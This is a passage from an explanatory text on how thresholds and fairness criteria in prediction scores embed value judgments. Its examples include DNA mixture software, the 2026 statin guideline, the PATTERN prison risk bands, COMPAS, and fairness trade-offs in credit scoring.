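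Cybergenetics maintains that both programs were right, each for its own data and method, and that Thompson, whom it says the prosecutor had retained, misunderstood them. It also reports that STRmix's ratios spanned 12 orders of magnitude when it varied the threshold. The company sells one of the two programs, so it has an interest in the dispute. But in defending them it concedes Thompson's main point, because a ratio that one setting can change by a factor of a trillion depends on more than the sample.

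Thompson wanted analysts to vary the threshold in casework and to report results for different numbers of contributors. Other forensic scientists objected that this leaves the analyst with a list of ratios and no principled way to choose among them. They would set the threshold once, where peaks become reliable, and have the software average over the possible numbers of contributors. Averaging is a good answer for the number of contributors, because the data provide evidence about it. A fixed threshold is still a choice, but the laboratory makes it in its manual rather than in each case, which at least prevents anyone from picking the setting that suits their side.

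Such gaps are not typical. Jenkins, of the Virginia Department of Forensic Science, reports that the two programs agreed in about 91% of 152 comparisons on mock samples. They counted as agreeing if both supported the person's presence, both opposed it or both were inconclusive, so results of 24 and 16.7 million could also count as agreement. A third program, EuroForMix, usually comes within a factor of ten of STRmix on mixtures, according to the review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* (2026). Yet the files that accompany *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems* (2021) include mixtures on which STRmix and EuroForMix differed more than a thousandfold, with STRmix higher in one example and EuroForMix in another. Programs that usually agree can therefore still differ widely on a particular defendant's sample.

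### Applying the test for a value judgment

The table covers two of the three questions for reviewing a number. It leaves out the question about harm because the answer is yes for every choice here.

| Choice | Would more data settle it? | Would different aims change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bands and smoothing | Mostly | Slightly, if ease of explanation matters |
| How refused applicants would have repaid | Yes, if someone lends to them | No |
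| Rounding to a few whole points | No | Yes |
| Race in the kidney equation | No | Yes |
| Neighbourhood in a reoffending score | Only its effect on accuracy | Yes |
| Who else could have left the DNA | Partly | No |
| Height at which a DNA peak counts | Partly | Yes |

The choice of bands, smoothing and alternative suspects involves ordinary modelling uncertainty, so analysts should report how much the result changes under different choices. Excluding race or a neighbourhood is a value judgment and needs to be defended in terms of fairness or harm, though its factual effects, such as any loss of accuracy, can still be measured.

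The DNA threshold is harder to place. More experiments can show how often a peak of a given height is noise, but not what rate is acceptable. Lowering the threshold reduces the risk of discarding real DNA but raises the risk of counting noise as a person's DNA. In the California case, the discarded peaks might have strengthened the defendant's claim, but in another case such peaks might have helped to convict an innocent man. A laboratory has to set the threshold before it knows which kind of case it will get, so this is the kind of decision Heather Douglas described for tumours that are hard to classify.

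Reject inference estimates how refused applicants would have repaid, which is a question of fact. The lender could answer it by making some loans it expects to lose money on. Whether it should run that experiment, and whether the lender, its other customers or the public should pay for it, are value judgments that repayment records can't settle.

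## Setting the threshold for action

Once a score has produced a probability, somebody has to decide how high it must be before anyone acts on it. The lender's threshold of one third came from comparing the loss from a default with the profit from a repaid loan. The same reasoning gives a threshold for any decision of this kind. Anyone can also work backward from a published threshold to calculate the relative harm it implies for the two kinds of error.

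### From the costs of errors to a threshold

Suppose that acting brings a benefit if the outcome would otherwise occur and does harm if it would not. If the probability of the outcome is p, the average result of acting is p × benefit − (1 − p) × harm. This is above zero when p is greater than the following threshold:

threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

This is the formula Dressel derived for the perfect scientist, with its four values reduced to two differences. For the lender, the harm is 1 and the benefit is 2, so the threshold is one third. If a default cost four times what a repaid loan earns, the threshold would be 20%, and the lender would also refuse existing customers with a missed payment, 24% of whom default.

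The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit, so nobody has to put a price on either. The ratio can also be calculated from the threshold, since the benefit equals (1 − threshold) ÷ threshold times the harm.

| Threshold | Implied benefit of acting rightly, as a multiple of the harm of acting wrongly |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 33% | 2 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 3% | 32 |

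Software often sets the threshold at 50% by default. In the study of ovarian tumours by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, a model with that threshold detected only about 30% of the cancers. A doctor who relied on it would be treating a false alarm over a benign tumour as equal in seriousness to a missed cancer, which few doctors believe. Lowering the threshold to 19.2%, the rate of cancer in the training data, implies that a missed cancer is about four times as bad as a false alarm. That may be closer to most people's view, but only by luck, because the rate of cancer in a dataset has no bearing on how bad it is to miss one.

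The formula assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. If a score reports twice everyone's true risk, a doctor who applies a threshold of 10% is really acting at 5%. The formula also assumes that harm and benefit are the same for everyone. If a drug works less well in old people, their threshold should be higher. We can calculate the exchange rate that would justify a threshold, but the people who set it may have had another reason, or just copied an earlier number.

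### Comparing scores without agreeing on a threshold

A hospital may need to choose between two scores when its doctors disagree about the threshold. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, explain a method for this. It rewards a score for its true positives, the cases it rightly treats as ones where the outcome will occur, and subtracts the false positives at the exchange rate that the threshold implies. With N cases in total, the formula is:

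net benefit = true positives ÷ N − (false positives ÷ N) × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)

Their example concerns 100 men with high levels of the blood protein PSA, which can be a sign of prostate cancer. Twenty-five of the men have an aggressive cancer. A biopsy would find it, but biopsies are unpleasant and can cause infections. A new blood marker is positive in 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25 with cancer. Doing biopsies only on men with a positive marker would spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy and miss three cancers. A urologist who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so counts an unnecessary biopsy as one ninth of a cancer found. The table gives the net benefit per 100 men at that threshold and two others.

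| Threshold | Biopsy all the men | Biopsy only men with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| 10% | 16.7 | 16.4 |
| 20% | 6.3 | 9.5 |

A net benefit of 16.4 is equivalent to finding 16.4 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, the urologist should ignore the marker, and at 20%, a more cautious colleague should use it. Ignoring the marker and using it are equally good at a threshold of just under 11%.

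In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed the decision curve, a plot of net benefit over a range of thresholds. If one score has the highest net benefit across the whole range of thresholds that people consider reasonable, a hospital can adopt it without settling whose values are right. The lender's simple score gives every applicant either 40% or 4.7%, so its decision curve would show that it is useful at any threshold between those figures. A lender with a threshold below 4.7% should refuse everyone, and one with a threshold above 40% should lend to everyone.

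A decision curve can't show which threshold to use. In the table, the net benefit of biopsying every man falls from 21.1 to 6.3 as the threshold rises, although the biopsies and their results are the same. Only the weight given to an unnecessary biopsy changes. Choosing the threshold where the curve is highest would mean choosing whichever values make the policy look best. Net benefits can be compared only at the same threshold.

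Somebody also has to choose the range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues describe a urologist who chooses 5% to 20%. He argues that nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because the risk of cancer should be higher than the risk of infection from the biopsy, which is about 4%. This comparison makes sense only if an infection is about as bad as a delayed diagnosis of aggressive cancer. Vickers and colleagues accept that such judgments are subjective, but say a researcher needs only a rough idea of which thresholds would be unreasonable. A rough range is enough for comparing scores, but a man with an 8% risk still has to decide whether to have the biopsy.

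### One threshold for everyone, or one for each patient

The best argument for letting patients choose the threshold is that they live with both kinds of error. Suppose two men each have an 8% risk of aggressive prostate cancer. One dreads medical procedures and would want a biopsy only above 15%. The other watched his father die of the disease and would want one above 5%. A common threshold of 10% would deny the second man the biopsy he wants. A doctor with a calibrated probability can apply each man's own threshold, a division of labour that many philosophers attribute to Jeffrey.

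The argument fails when the decision can also harm other people. A loan applicant would set the threshold for refusing a loan at 100%, and a prisoner would do the same for refusing early release. A patient with liver failure cannot choose the threshold for receiving a liver, because another patient would go without one.

Even when a decision affects only the patient, a common threshold has advantages. Many people have never thought about how many biopsies they would accept to find one cancer, and their answer can depend on how the doctor asks. Vickers and colleagues mention that an anxious doctor might recommend a biopsy even when the predicted risk is low. A common threshold also protects less confident or less informed patients, who might otherwise get less treatment than others with the same risk. Emergency departments have no time to discuss each patient's preferences.

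In most of medicine, a common threshold can determine when a doctor should offer a treatment, while the patient decides whether to accept it. The threshold still has large effects, because most patients never discuss a treatment unless their doctor brings it up.

### The 2026 cholesterol guideline

Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol and so reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes. US doctors decide whether to recommend them to healthy people partly by estimating each person's risk over the next ten years. In 2026 a group of medical societies, led by the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, published a new guideline that changed both the risk score and the thresholds for recommending treatment.

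The new score is PREVENT, the set of equations from which the heart association had removed race. According to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a pocket version of the guideline, PREVENT is better calibrated than the older pooled cohort equations and tends to give estimates 40% to 50% lower for the same patient. Someone whose estimated risk used to be 8% might now get an estimate of 4% to 5%. Under the previous guideline, from 2018, doctors recommended a statin at 7.5%, so if that threshold had been kept, many people would no longer have been recommended one.

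The new guideline lowered the thresholds. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, it strongly recommends a statin (class 1) for people with a ten-year risk of 5% or more. For people with a risk between 3% and 5%, the recommendation is weaker (class 2), and a statin is considered reasonable after the doctor and patient have discussed it. The class 2 recommendation also covers some people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3%, if their 30-year risk is at least 10% or their LDL (harmful) cholesterol is between 160 and 189 milligrams per decilitre.

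*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many people these changes affect. It pools data from 2011 to 2023 on 24,199 people aged 30 to 79 from a national health survey that measures blood pressure, cholesterol and other risk factors. With survey weights, this sample represents about 180 million adults. The researchers calculated each person's risk with both sets of equations and counted everyone who qualified for a statin or already took one.

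| Change | Effect on the number of adults |
|---|---|
| New equations with the old 7.5% threshold | −10.4 million |
| Lowering the threshold from 7.5% to 5% | +7.4 million |
| Net effect on the strong recommendation | −3.0 million |
| Net effect when the weaker recommendations also count | +20.8 million |

Under the strong recommendation, the total fell from 77.5 million to 74.5 million. With the weaker recommendations in both guidelines included, it rose from 86.2 million to 107.0 million. Most of that increase came from the 30-year criterion, which most people aged 40 to 59 met. The guideline therefore either shrank the group or greatly enlarged it, depending on whether doctors act on recommendations worded as "reasonable". Diao and colleagues warn that health systems have not agreed on which class to apply, so two clinics could treat the same patient differently.

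The effects also differed between groups. This table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of each group who qualify for or already take a statin.

| Group | Strong recommendation | With the weaker ones |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.6 | +11.4 |
| Men | −4.0 | +11.7 |
| Aged 40–49 | −2.1 | +14.8 |
| Aged 50–59 | −6.0 | +19.7 |
| Aged 60–69 | −5.0 | +3.3 |
| White | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Black | −4.3 | +6.2 |
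| Hispanic | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian | −0.9 | +11.0 |

Black adults lost the most under the strong recommendation and gained the least when the weaker ones are counted. Diao and colleagues think this is probably because the old equations gave Black adults a higher starting risk and PREVENT does not. If PREVENT is as well calibrated for Black adults as the guideline maintains, the lower estimates correct an error. But Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to die of cardiovascular disease and less likely to get statins when guidelines recommend them, so the change could widen an existing gap in treatment.

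The largest change under the strong recommendation was among people aged 76 to 79, of whom 94% now qualify or already take a statin, up from 60%. The 2018 guideline had no risk threshold for people over 75. A meta-analysis of 28 trials, which Diao and colleagues cite, found that statins protect people over 75 less well than people aged 65 to 75. A smaller benefit calls for a higher threshold, but the new guideline uses the same 5% for a 78-year-old as for a 50-year-old.

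Other researchers used the same national survey and got similar totals. The American College of Cardiology's *NHANES Analyses Shed Light on Expanded Statin Eligibility, Treatment Gaps* reports on three July 2026 JAMA studies. In one, Timothy Anderson and colleagues estimated that 21.5 million people had become eligible for statins, bringing the total to 88 million, nearly two thirds of adults aged 30 to 79 without cardiovascular disease. In another, Allison Peng and colleagues found that the new equations moved 22% of people aged 40 to 79 into a different risk category, with twice as many moving down as up.

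The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* describes a study in the cardiology journal JACC that put the increase in statin eligibility at nearly 25 million people, counting only those not yet taking cholesterol drugs. Among people aged 30 to 59, the study found 8 million with a ten-year risk of at least 3% and another 16 million who met only the 30-year criterion.

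All these studies count people who meet the criteria, not people who will take a statin. They also cannot test the 30-year estimates, because the survey has not recorded who had a heart attack or stroke over 30 years.

### Harms and benefits, or numbers of patients?

Guideline Central lists three reasons for the new thresholds. PREVENT's risk estimates are lower than those of the old equations, a 3% threshold covers about as many adults as 5% did before, and trials show that the benefits of statins exceed the harms once risk reaches about 3%. The second reason is about how many people to treat, while the third compares benefits and harms.

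A moderate dose of a statin prevents about 35% of heart attacks and strokes, and over ten years it causes one new case of diabetes for every 100 people who take it. Among 100 people with a risk of 3%, three would have a heart attack or stroke without the drug. The statin prevents about one of these and causes one case of diabetes. Guideline Central plots this break-even point, which is 0.01 ÷ 0.35, or 2.9%.

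This result treats a heart attack or stroke as no worse than a new case of diabetes. Most people would probably disagree, particularly because those who develop diabetes on a statin almost always had high blood sugar already. If a heart attack or stroke is three times as bad, the threshold falls to about 1%. But the calculation also ignores the inconvenience of taking a tablet every day, which affects everyone treated, while only about 1 in 100 people at this risk avoid a heart attack or stroke as a result. Someone who would need at least a 1 in 200 chance of avoiding one to put up with that inconvenience for ten years has a threshold of 4.3%, if they consider the two outcomes equally bad. The 35% and the 1 in 100 come from trials, but no trial can settle how bad a heart attack or stroke is compared with diabetes.

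The guideline's advice on doses implies a different rate. High doses prevent about 45% of heart attacks and strokes and cause diabetes in about one person in 33. Guideline Central puts the break-even point for high doses, compared with no statin, at about 7%. But patients who qualify for a high dose could take a moderate one instead. For 100 people with a risk of 10%, moving from a moderate to a high dose prevents one more heart attack or stroke and causes two more cases of diabetes. The guideline recommends the high dose from 10%, which makes sense on these figures only if a heart attack or stroke is at least twice as bad as diabetes. If it is twice as bad, the threshold for a moderate dose would be about 1.4% instead of 3%. The panel may have had good reasons for the difference, such as the burden of starting any drug, but the break-even calculation doesn't include them.

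The number of patients a threshold would treat is a weaker reason for choosing it. If the old 7.5% threshold had come from weighing harms against benefits, learning that the old equations overstated risk would be a reason to keep 7.5% and treat fewer people, because the patients just above the line had a real risk below 7.5%. Lowering the threshold to keep the group the same size assumes that the old group was about right. Under the new equations, the old class 2 threshold of 5% becomes 2.5% to 3%, so the new 3% threshold is largely the old one restated.

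The two reasons happen to support the same number, so nobody can tell from the threshold alone which of them persuaded the panel. In Ward's terms, the wish to keep the group stable could have been the motive and the trials the justification. That justification does not depend on the old equations, because the trials counted actual heart attacks and strokes. EBSCO, which publishes evidence summaries for doctors, notes that the lower thresholds are based mainly on one large meta-analysis and that no new trials support them.

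Head counts cannot explain the 30-year criterion, which added millions of people. A similar calculation gives it some support. Among 100 people with a 30-year risk of 10%, a statin would prevent 3.5 heart attacks or strokes if it kept preventing 35% of them, and would cause three cases of diabetes if that harm continued at the same rate. But this compares 30 years of treatment with none. A 45-year-old could instead start when their ten-year risk reaches 3%, which would avoid years of tablets and keep part of the benefit. The JACC study argues that cholesterol does its damage cumulatively, so early treatment prevents harm that later treatment can't undo. Only long follow-up can show how much harm it prevents, but whether that is worth an extra ten years of tablets is a value judgment that a patient is well placed to make.

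### Risk bands in US federal prisons

Many scores have several thresholds, which divide people into bands such as "low" and "high". The First Step Act, a 2018 US law, requires the Bureau of Prisons to sort federal prisoners into minimum, low, medium and high risk, and the Bureau has used a tool called PATTERN to do this since 2020. PATTERN adds up points for facts such as age, criminal history and behaviour in prison. It has separate versions for men and women, and for general and violent recidivism. General recidivism means a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years of release, and violent recidivism means an arrest for a violent act in the same period. A prisoner's final band is the higher of the general and violent bands.

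The boundary between low and medium matters most, because credits towards early release depend on it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) explains the rules. Prisoners with eligible offences earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in approved programmes, or 15 days if they are in the minimum or low band. Generally, only people in those two bands can use the credits to move early to supervised release or to custody outside prison, such as home confinement. A man who spends 300 days in programmes can earn 150 days of credit in the low band. In the medium band he would earn 100, and could normally use them only if his risk fell or a warden made an exception.

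PATTERN's developers described the first boundaries as multiples of the average rate of recidivism. In the original version, the multiples for the minimum, low and high bands of the general tool were 0.25, 0.50 and 1.66. When the developers revised the tool in 2020, the multiples became 0.20, 0.50 and 1.50, but the share of prisoners in each band stayed about the same. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* concluded that the shares had apparently determined the multiples. The outside consultants who wrote the review then set the boundaries of the next version, PATTERN 1.3, to reproduce the previous version's shares and recidivism rates as closely as possible.

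Fixed shares make sense when places are limited, as they were in the health care programme that enrolled patients above the 97th percentile. But under the First Step Act, no quota limits how many prisoners can earn credits. If the boundaries keep the shares constant, a prisoner's band depends on how he compares with other prisoners, so the same number would still be "high risk" even if every prisoner's risk fell by a fifth. Here, the multiple of the average rate mostly reflected an earlier decision about how many people to put in each band, rather than a judgment about danger.

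In April 2022 the Attorney General changed the boundaries for general recidivism. The changes for men are below, with recidivism rates for men released in fiscal years 2016 and 2017.

| Band | Old scores | Recidivism | New scores | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −22 to 11 | 11% | −22 to 5 | 9% |
| Low | 12 to 32 | 30% | 6 to 39 | 33% |
| Medium | 33 to 44 | 53% | 40 to 54 | 63% |
| High | 45 to 109 | 74% | 55 to 109 | 80% |

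The department said it aimed to let more people earn credits, reduce racial disparities and continue protecting the public. It estimated that the share of men in the two lower bands would rise from 44% to 55%, and the share of women from 78% to 83%.

Men with scores from 33 to 39 gained the most, because they moved from medium to low. Figures in the two reports imply that about 49% of these men were arrested again or returned to custody. Since risk rises with the score, the old boundary corresponded to a probability below 49% and the new one to a probability above it. If each boundary reflects how bad the two possible mistakes are, the old one implies that a mistaken early release is worse than a mistaken refusal, and the new one implies that the two are about equally bad, or that the refusal is slightly worse.

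There are reasonable arguments for that exchange rate. All these men will leave prison anyway, so the change affects only when they leave. Some arrests are for minor offences, and some people who are arrested have committed no crime. The prospect of earning credits may also persuade more prisoners to join programmes that reduce reoffending. But the "low risk" label is misleading, because it now covers men who are about as likely as not to be arrested again along with men whose risk is close to 10%. The Dutch tool OxRec, which looks only two years ahead, would put a man with a 49% risk near the top of its medium band.

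The department kept the boundaries for violent recidivism. Among men, the rate was 9% in the low band and 20% in the medium band, so the boundary between the bands lies between those rates. That boundary implies that releasing a man early who is later arrested for violence is four to ten times as bad as holding back a man who would not be. Keeping the boundaries was the main safeguard in the change, because a man who scores low on the general tool but medium on the violent one still cannot use his credits.

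### What reviewers objected to

Some of PATTERN's early problems were errors. The 2021 review found that mistakes in the original data had distorted its weights. For more than 20% of people in federal custody in November 2020, the band that staff had recorded by hand differed from the computer's result. The bureau has since automated the scoring, and PATTERN 1.3 has corrected weights.

The racial disparities remain. The table shows the department's estimates of the share of men in the two lower bands of the general tool.

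| Group | Old boundaries | New boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| White | 55.7% | 65.2% |
| Black | 31.7% | 43.1% |
| Hispanic | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Native American | 21.7% | 33.8% |
| Asian | 70.0% | 78.9% |

On these figures, the ratio between the white and Black shares fell from 1.76 to 1.51. The department's report gives the second ratio as 1.42, which does not match the shares it reports. The difference between the shares fell only slightly, from 24.0 to 22.1 percentage points. The ratio would shrink even if every group gained the same number of points. The Black share rose by 11.5 points and the white share by 9.5, so most of the improvement in the ratio came from moving the threshold for everyone.

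The department acknowledged that moving the boundaries does not correct the predictions. For a given score, the general tool overstates the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white prisoners, and understates the risk of Native Americans. At the old boundary between low and medium risk for women, about 54% of white women reoffended, compared with about 44% of Black and Hispanic women. The same score threshold therefore corresponded to different probabilities of reoffending for different groups, and it also produced unequal error rates.

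The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) found the same pattern of overstatement among people released in fiscal year 2019. By then, members of the public and outside experts had raised a more basic objection to how the tool defines recidivism, and the institute says it is considering that objection. Arrests depend partly on where the police look, so the bureau began work with the University of California, Berkeley in September 2023 on measuring reconviction instead. As of the 2024 report, it was not known when the new data would be ready.

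If the bureau makes that change, it will have to redraw the bands again, because fewer people are reconvicted than rearrested and every probability will fall. It could keep the same share of prisoners in each band, as the 2021 version did. Or it could decide how much worse a mistaken release is than a mistaken refusal, set the boundaries accordingly, and accept whatever shares result.

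## Deciding which error rates must be equal between groups

Recalibrating PATTERN for each racial group would make its scores mean the same thing for everyone, but it would not equalize the tool's error rates. When an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a score that is right on average for both groups will nearly always produce some type of error more often in one of them. Somebody therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters most.

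The lender's customers are a small example of this. It has 400 existing customers, 5% of whom default, and 600 new customers, 13.3% of whom default. In both groups, 60% of defaulters and 10% of repayers have a missed payment on file. The lender keeps its threshold of one third but can choose its priors. If it uses a prior of 10% for everyone, it refuses all 150 applicants with a missed payment. If it uses each group's own base rate as the prior, it refuses only the 100 who are new.

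| | One prior: existing | One prior: new | Separate priors: existing | Separate priors: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers refused | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Defaulters accepted | 40% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 24% | 48% | nobody refused | 48% |

Using one prior for both groups makes the error rates match, but the 40% score is too high for existing customers and too low for new ones. Separate priors give the right probabilities, but then only new customers are mistakenly refused. The arithmetic is correct in both schemes. If the two groups were races, critics could call either scheme unfair, and the separate priors would also be illegal.

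### Why the error rates come apart

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed the conflict as an equation. It applies to any tool that flags some people and not others. If v is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome, then:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − false negative rate)

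The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for every tool. The table applies it to two groups of 1,000 people. In both, 60% of flagged people have the outcome, and the tool misses 40% of the people who have it.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Everyone flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged without the outcome | 40 | 80 |
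| People without the outcome | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 4.4% | 10% |

Doubling the base rate doubles the number of people flagged by mistake and shrinks the number who could be, which is why the false positive rate is 4.4% in one group and 10% in the other. A developer can close that gap only by creating a gap between the groups on another measure.

| What the developer makes equal | What then differs (base rate 10% against 20%) |
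|---|---|
| 60% of flagged people have the outcome, 40% of cases missed | False positive rate: 4.4% against 10% |
| 60% of flagged people have the outcome, false positive rate 4.4% | Cases missed: 40% against 73% |
| 40% of cases missed, false positive rate 4.4% | Flagged people who have the outcome: 60% against 77% |

Chouldechova's equation concerns a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, so the conflict exists before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

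- **Calibration within groups.** The score is calibrated in each group separately.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A short calculation shows why the three conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who have the outcome, and y the average score of those who do not. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate:

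p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. But if x is 40%, the equation gives a y of 6.7% when the base rate is 10%, and 15% when it is 20%. The same x and y can satisfy the equation for two different base rates only if x is 100% and y is zero.

The two exceptions are perfect prediction and equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Even when base rates are equal, a score that meets all three conditions may be useless, since giving everyone the base rate would meet them.

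The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so the same conflict arises whether a panel of judges estimates risk by hand or a computer does it. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend which condition to give up. More data can show how far apart the base rates are, but not which inequality is least bad.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, the commercial tool whose scores US judges see. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them police arrested again within two years. It counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk. These percentages come from the counts it published.

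| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not arrested again, share labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share labelled lower risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants, because those who stayed out of trouble were nearly twice as likely to have been labeled higher-risk as white defendants who did the same. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups (63% and 59%). Both were right by their own standards. In the theorem's terms, ProPublica objected that COMPAS violated the two balance conditions, and the tool's defenders showed that it was calibrated.

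The base rates explain much of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found. Suppose that 61% of flagged people in both groups were arrested again, and that COMPAS missed 38% of the people in each group who were arrested again. Chouldechova's equation would still give false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual gap was somewhat larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who were arrested again than of the white defendants who were.

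The two standards suit people in different positions. A judge looking at a high score needs to know how often people with that score are arrested again. A defendant who will not offend again has more reason to care how often the tool labels such defendants dangerous.

The economist Matias Barenstein showed in 2019 that ProPublica's data also contained an error. Its reporters had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but had kept those with a new arrest. This raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36% to 45%. The true shares in the first and last rows of the table are therefore lower, but the error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica had based its criticism.

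### One threshold for everyone

A threshold sets how many mistaken detentions to accept to prevent one crime. Using different thresholds for different races therefore means weighing the same harm differently depending on who suffers it. If judges detained white defendants at a 30% risk of violence and Black defendants at 40%, they would release some Black defendants who posed a higher risk than some white defendants they detained. The harm would fall on victims, many of whom live near the people released.

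Sam Corbett-Davies, Emma Pierson and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) that a single threshold for everyone prevents the most violent crime for a given number of detentions. Using the Broward County data, they estimated that equalising false positive rates while detaining the same number of people would increase violent crime by about 7%. That figure depends on using arrests to measure crime and on the accuracy of their risk estimates.

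A lender can also equalise error rates without helping anyone. The lender with separate priors refuses 10% of the new customers who would repay and no existing ones. It could equalise the rates by refusing the 50 existing customers with a missed payment, 38 of whom would repay, but no new customer would gain. It could instead equalise them by accepting everyone, which would help the 52 new customers it now refuses by mistake but also give loans to 48 who will default.

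A false positive rate also depends on who is in the group. In the example with a base rate of 20%, the tool wrongly flags 80 of 800 people. If the police arrested another 1,000 people from that group who posed no risk, and the tool flagged none of them, the rate would fall to 80 out of 1,800, or 4.4%, the same as the other group's.

### Equal error rates

A single threshold is fair only if the score is equally informative about each group, and calibration does not guarantee that. Suppose 1,000 applicants have almost empty credit files, and 35% of them would default. A calibrated score could give all of them 35%. A lender with a threshold of one third would then refuse all 1,000, including the 650 who would repay. The lender would miss this problem if it checked only calibration, but would see it in the group's false positive rate of 100%.

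Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro argued in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) that equalising error rates shifts the burden of poor prediction from the applicants to the decision-maker, who can improve the predictions. A lender that must accept the same share of good applicants from every group has a reason to pay for better information about the groups it predicts poorly, such as records of rent payments. It has less reason to do so under a single threshold, because the applicants bear most of the loss.

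In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that US credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their files contain less information. Using a model of the mortgage market, they estimated that making the scores equally precise would close about half of the gap in approval rates.

Unequal error rates are a good reason to investigate a score, but equalizing them is a poor target on its own. A reviewer can use Chouldechova's equation to calculate how large a gap the base rates would produce by themselves. If the actual gap is much larger, the data behind the score may be less informative about one group, and better records may help both the applicants and the lender.

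### Correcting the outcome data first

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute measured errors by comparing predictions with arrests. If the police arrest a larger share of offenders in one group than in another, neither side's percentages show how often the tool correctly predicts crime.

In both of the neighbourhoods described earlier, 40 of every 100 people on probation reoffend, but the police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first and a quarter in the second. A hypothetical tool flags 32 of the 40 reoffenders and 8 of the 60 others in each neighbourhood, and its flags do not affect who is arrested.

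| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| True share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 80% |
| True false positive rate | 13% | 13% |
| Share of flagged people with a recorded arrest | 40% | 20% |
| False positive rate measured from arrests | 30% | 36% |

The tool makes the same errors in both places, but the arrest records make it look less accurate and more unfair in the lightly policed one. A developer who adjusted the tool to equalise the recorded rates would introduce a real inequality. Here the true base rates are equal, so the theorem's second exception applies, and the apparent conflict comes entirely from the records.

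Better records will not always remove the conflict, because groups can also differ in how often the outcome really occurs. There is also usually no complete record of crimes to use instead of arrests. Better records are even less likely to remove the conflict in lending, because repayment records are already more reliable than arrest records.

### What fairness adjustments cost in credit scoring

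Hardt and colleagues tested several rules on the credit records that the Federal Reserve had used for its report to Congress. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the risk of default is below 18%, which means a default costs about 4.6 times what a repaid loan earns. They compared the profit under each rule with the highest possible profit.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| A separate threshold for each race, chosen for profit | 100% |
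| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Lend to the same share of future repayers in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalise both error rates | 80.2% |
| Approve the same share of each group | 69.8% |

Ignoring race barely reduced the lender's profit, and giving good borrowers in every group the same chance of a loan reduced it by about 7%. Equalising both error rates reduced it much more, partly because the lender had to make worse use of the scores that predicted well in order to match the groups.

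These profits were simulated from 2003 records and a single credit score. The simulation kept interest rates fixed and ignored what happens to borrowers who default. It also covered only people with credit files, so it cannot show how the rules would affect people without them.

Nikita Kozodoi, Johannes Jacob and Stefan Lessmann reported a more encouraging result in *Fairness in credit scoring* (2022). They tested several ways of adjusting scores on seven sets of loan data and found that lenders could reduce unequal treatment to a reasonable level while giving up relatively little profit. They compared younger and older applicants, though, so the finding may not carry over to racial groups whose recorded default rates differ more.

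In the loan example, the cost of equalising error rates depends on how the lender does it. With separate priors, the lender earns 744, counting 1 for each repaid loan and −2 for each default. Refusing every applicant with a missed payment equalises the error rates and lowers this to 730, a loss of 2%. Accepting everyone also equalises them and lowers it to 700, a loss of 6%, but everyone who would repay gets a loan.

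### The end of the "effects test" in Regulation B

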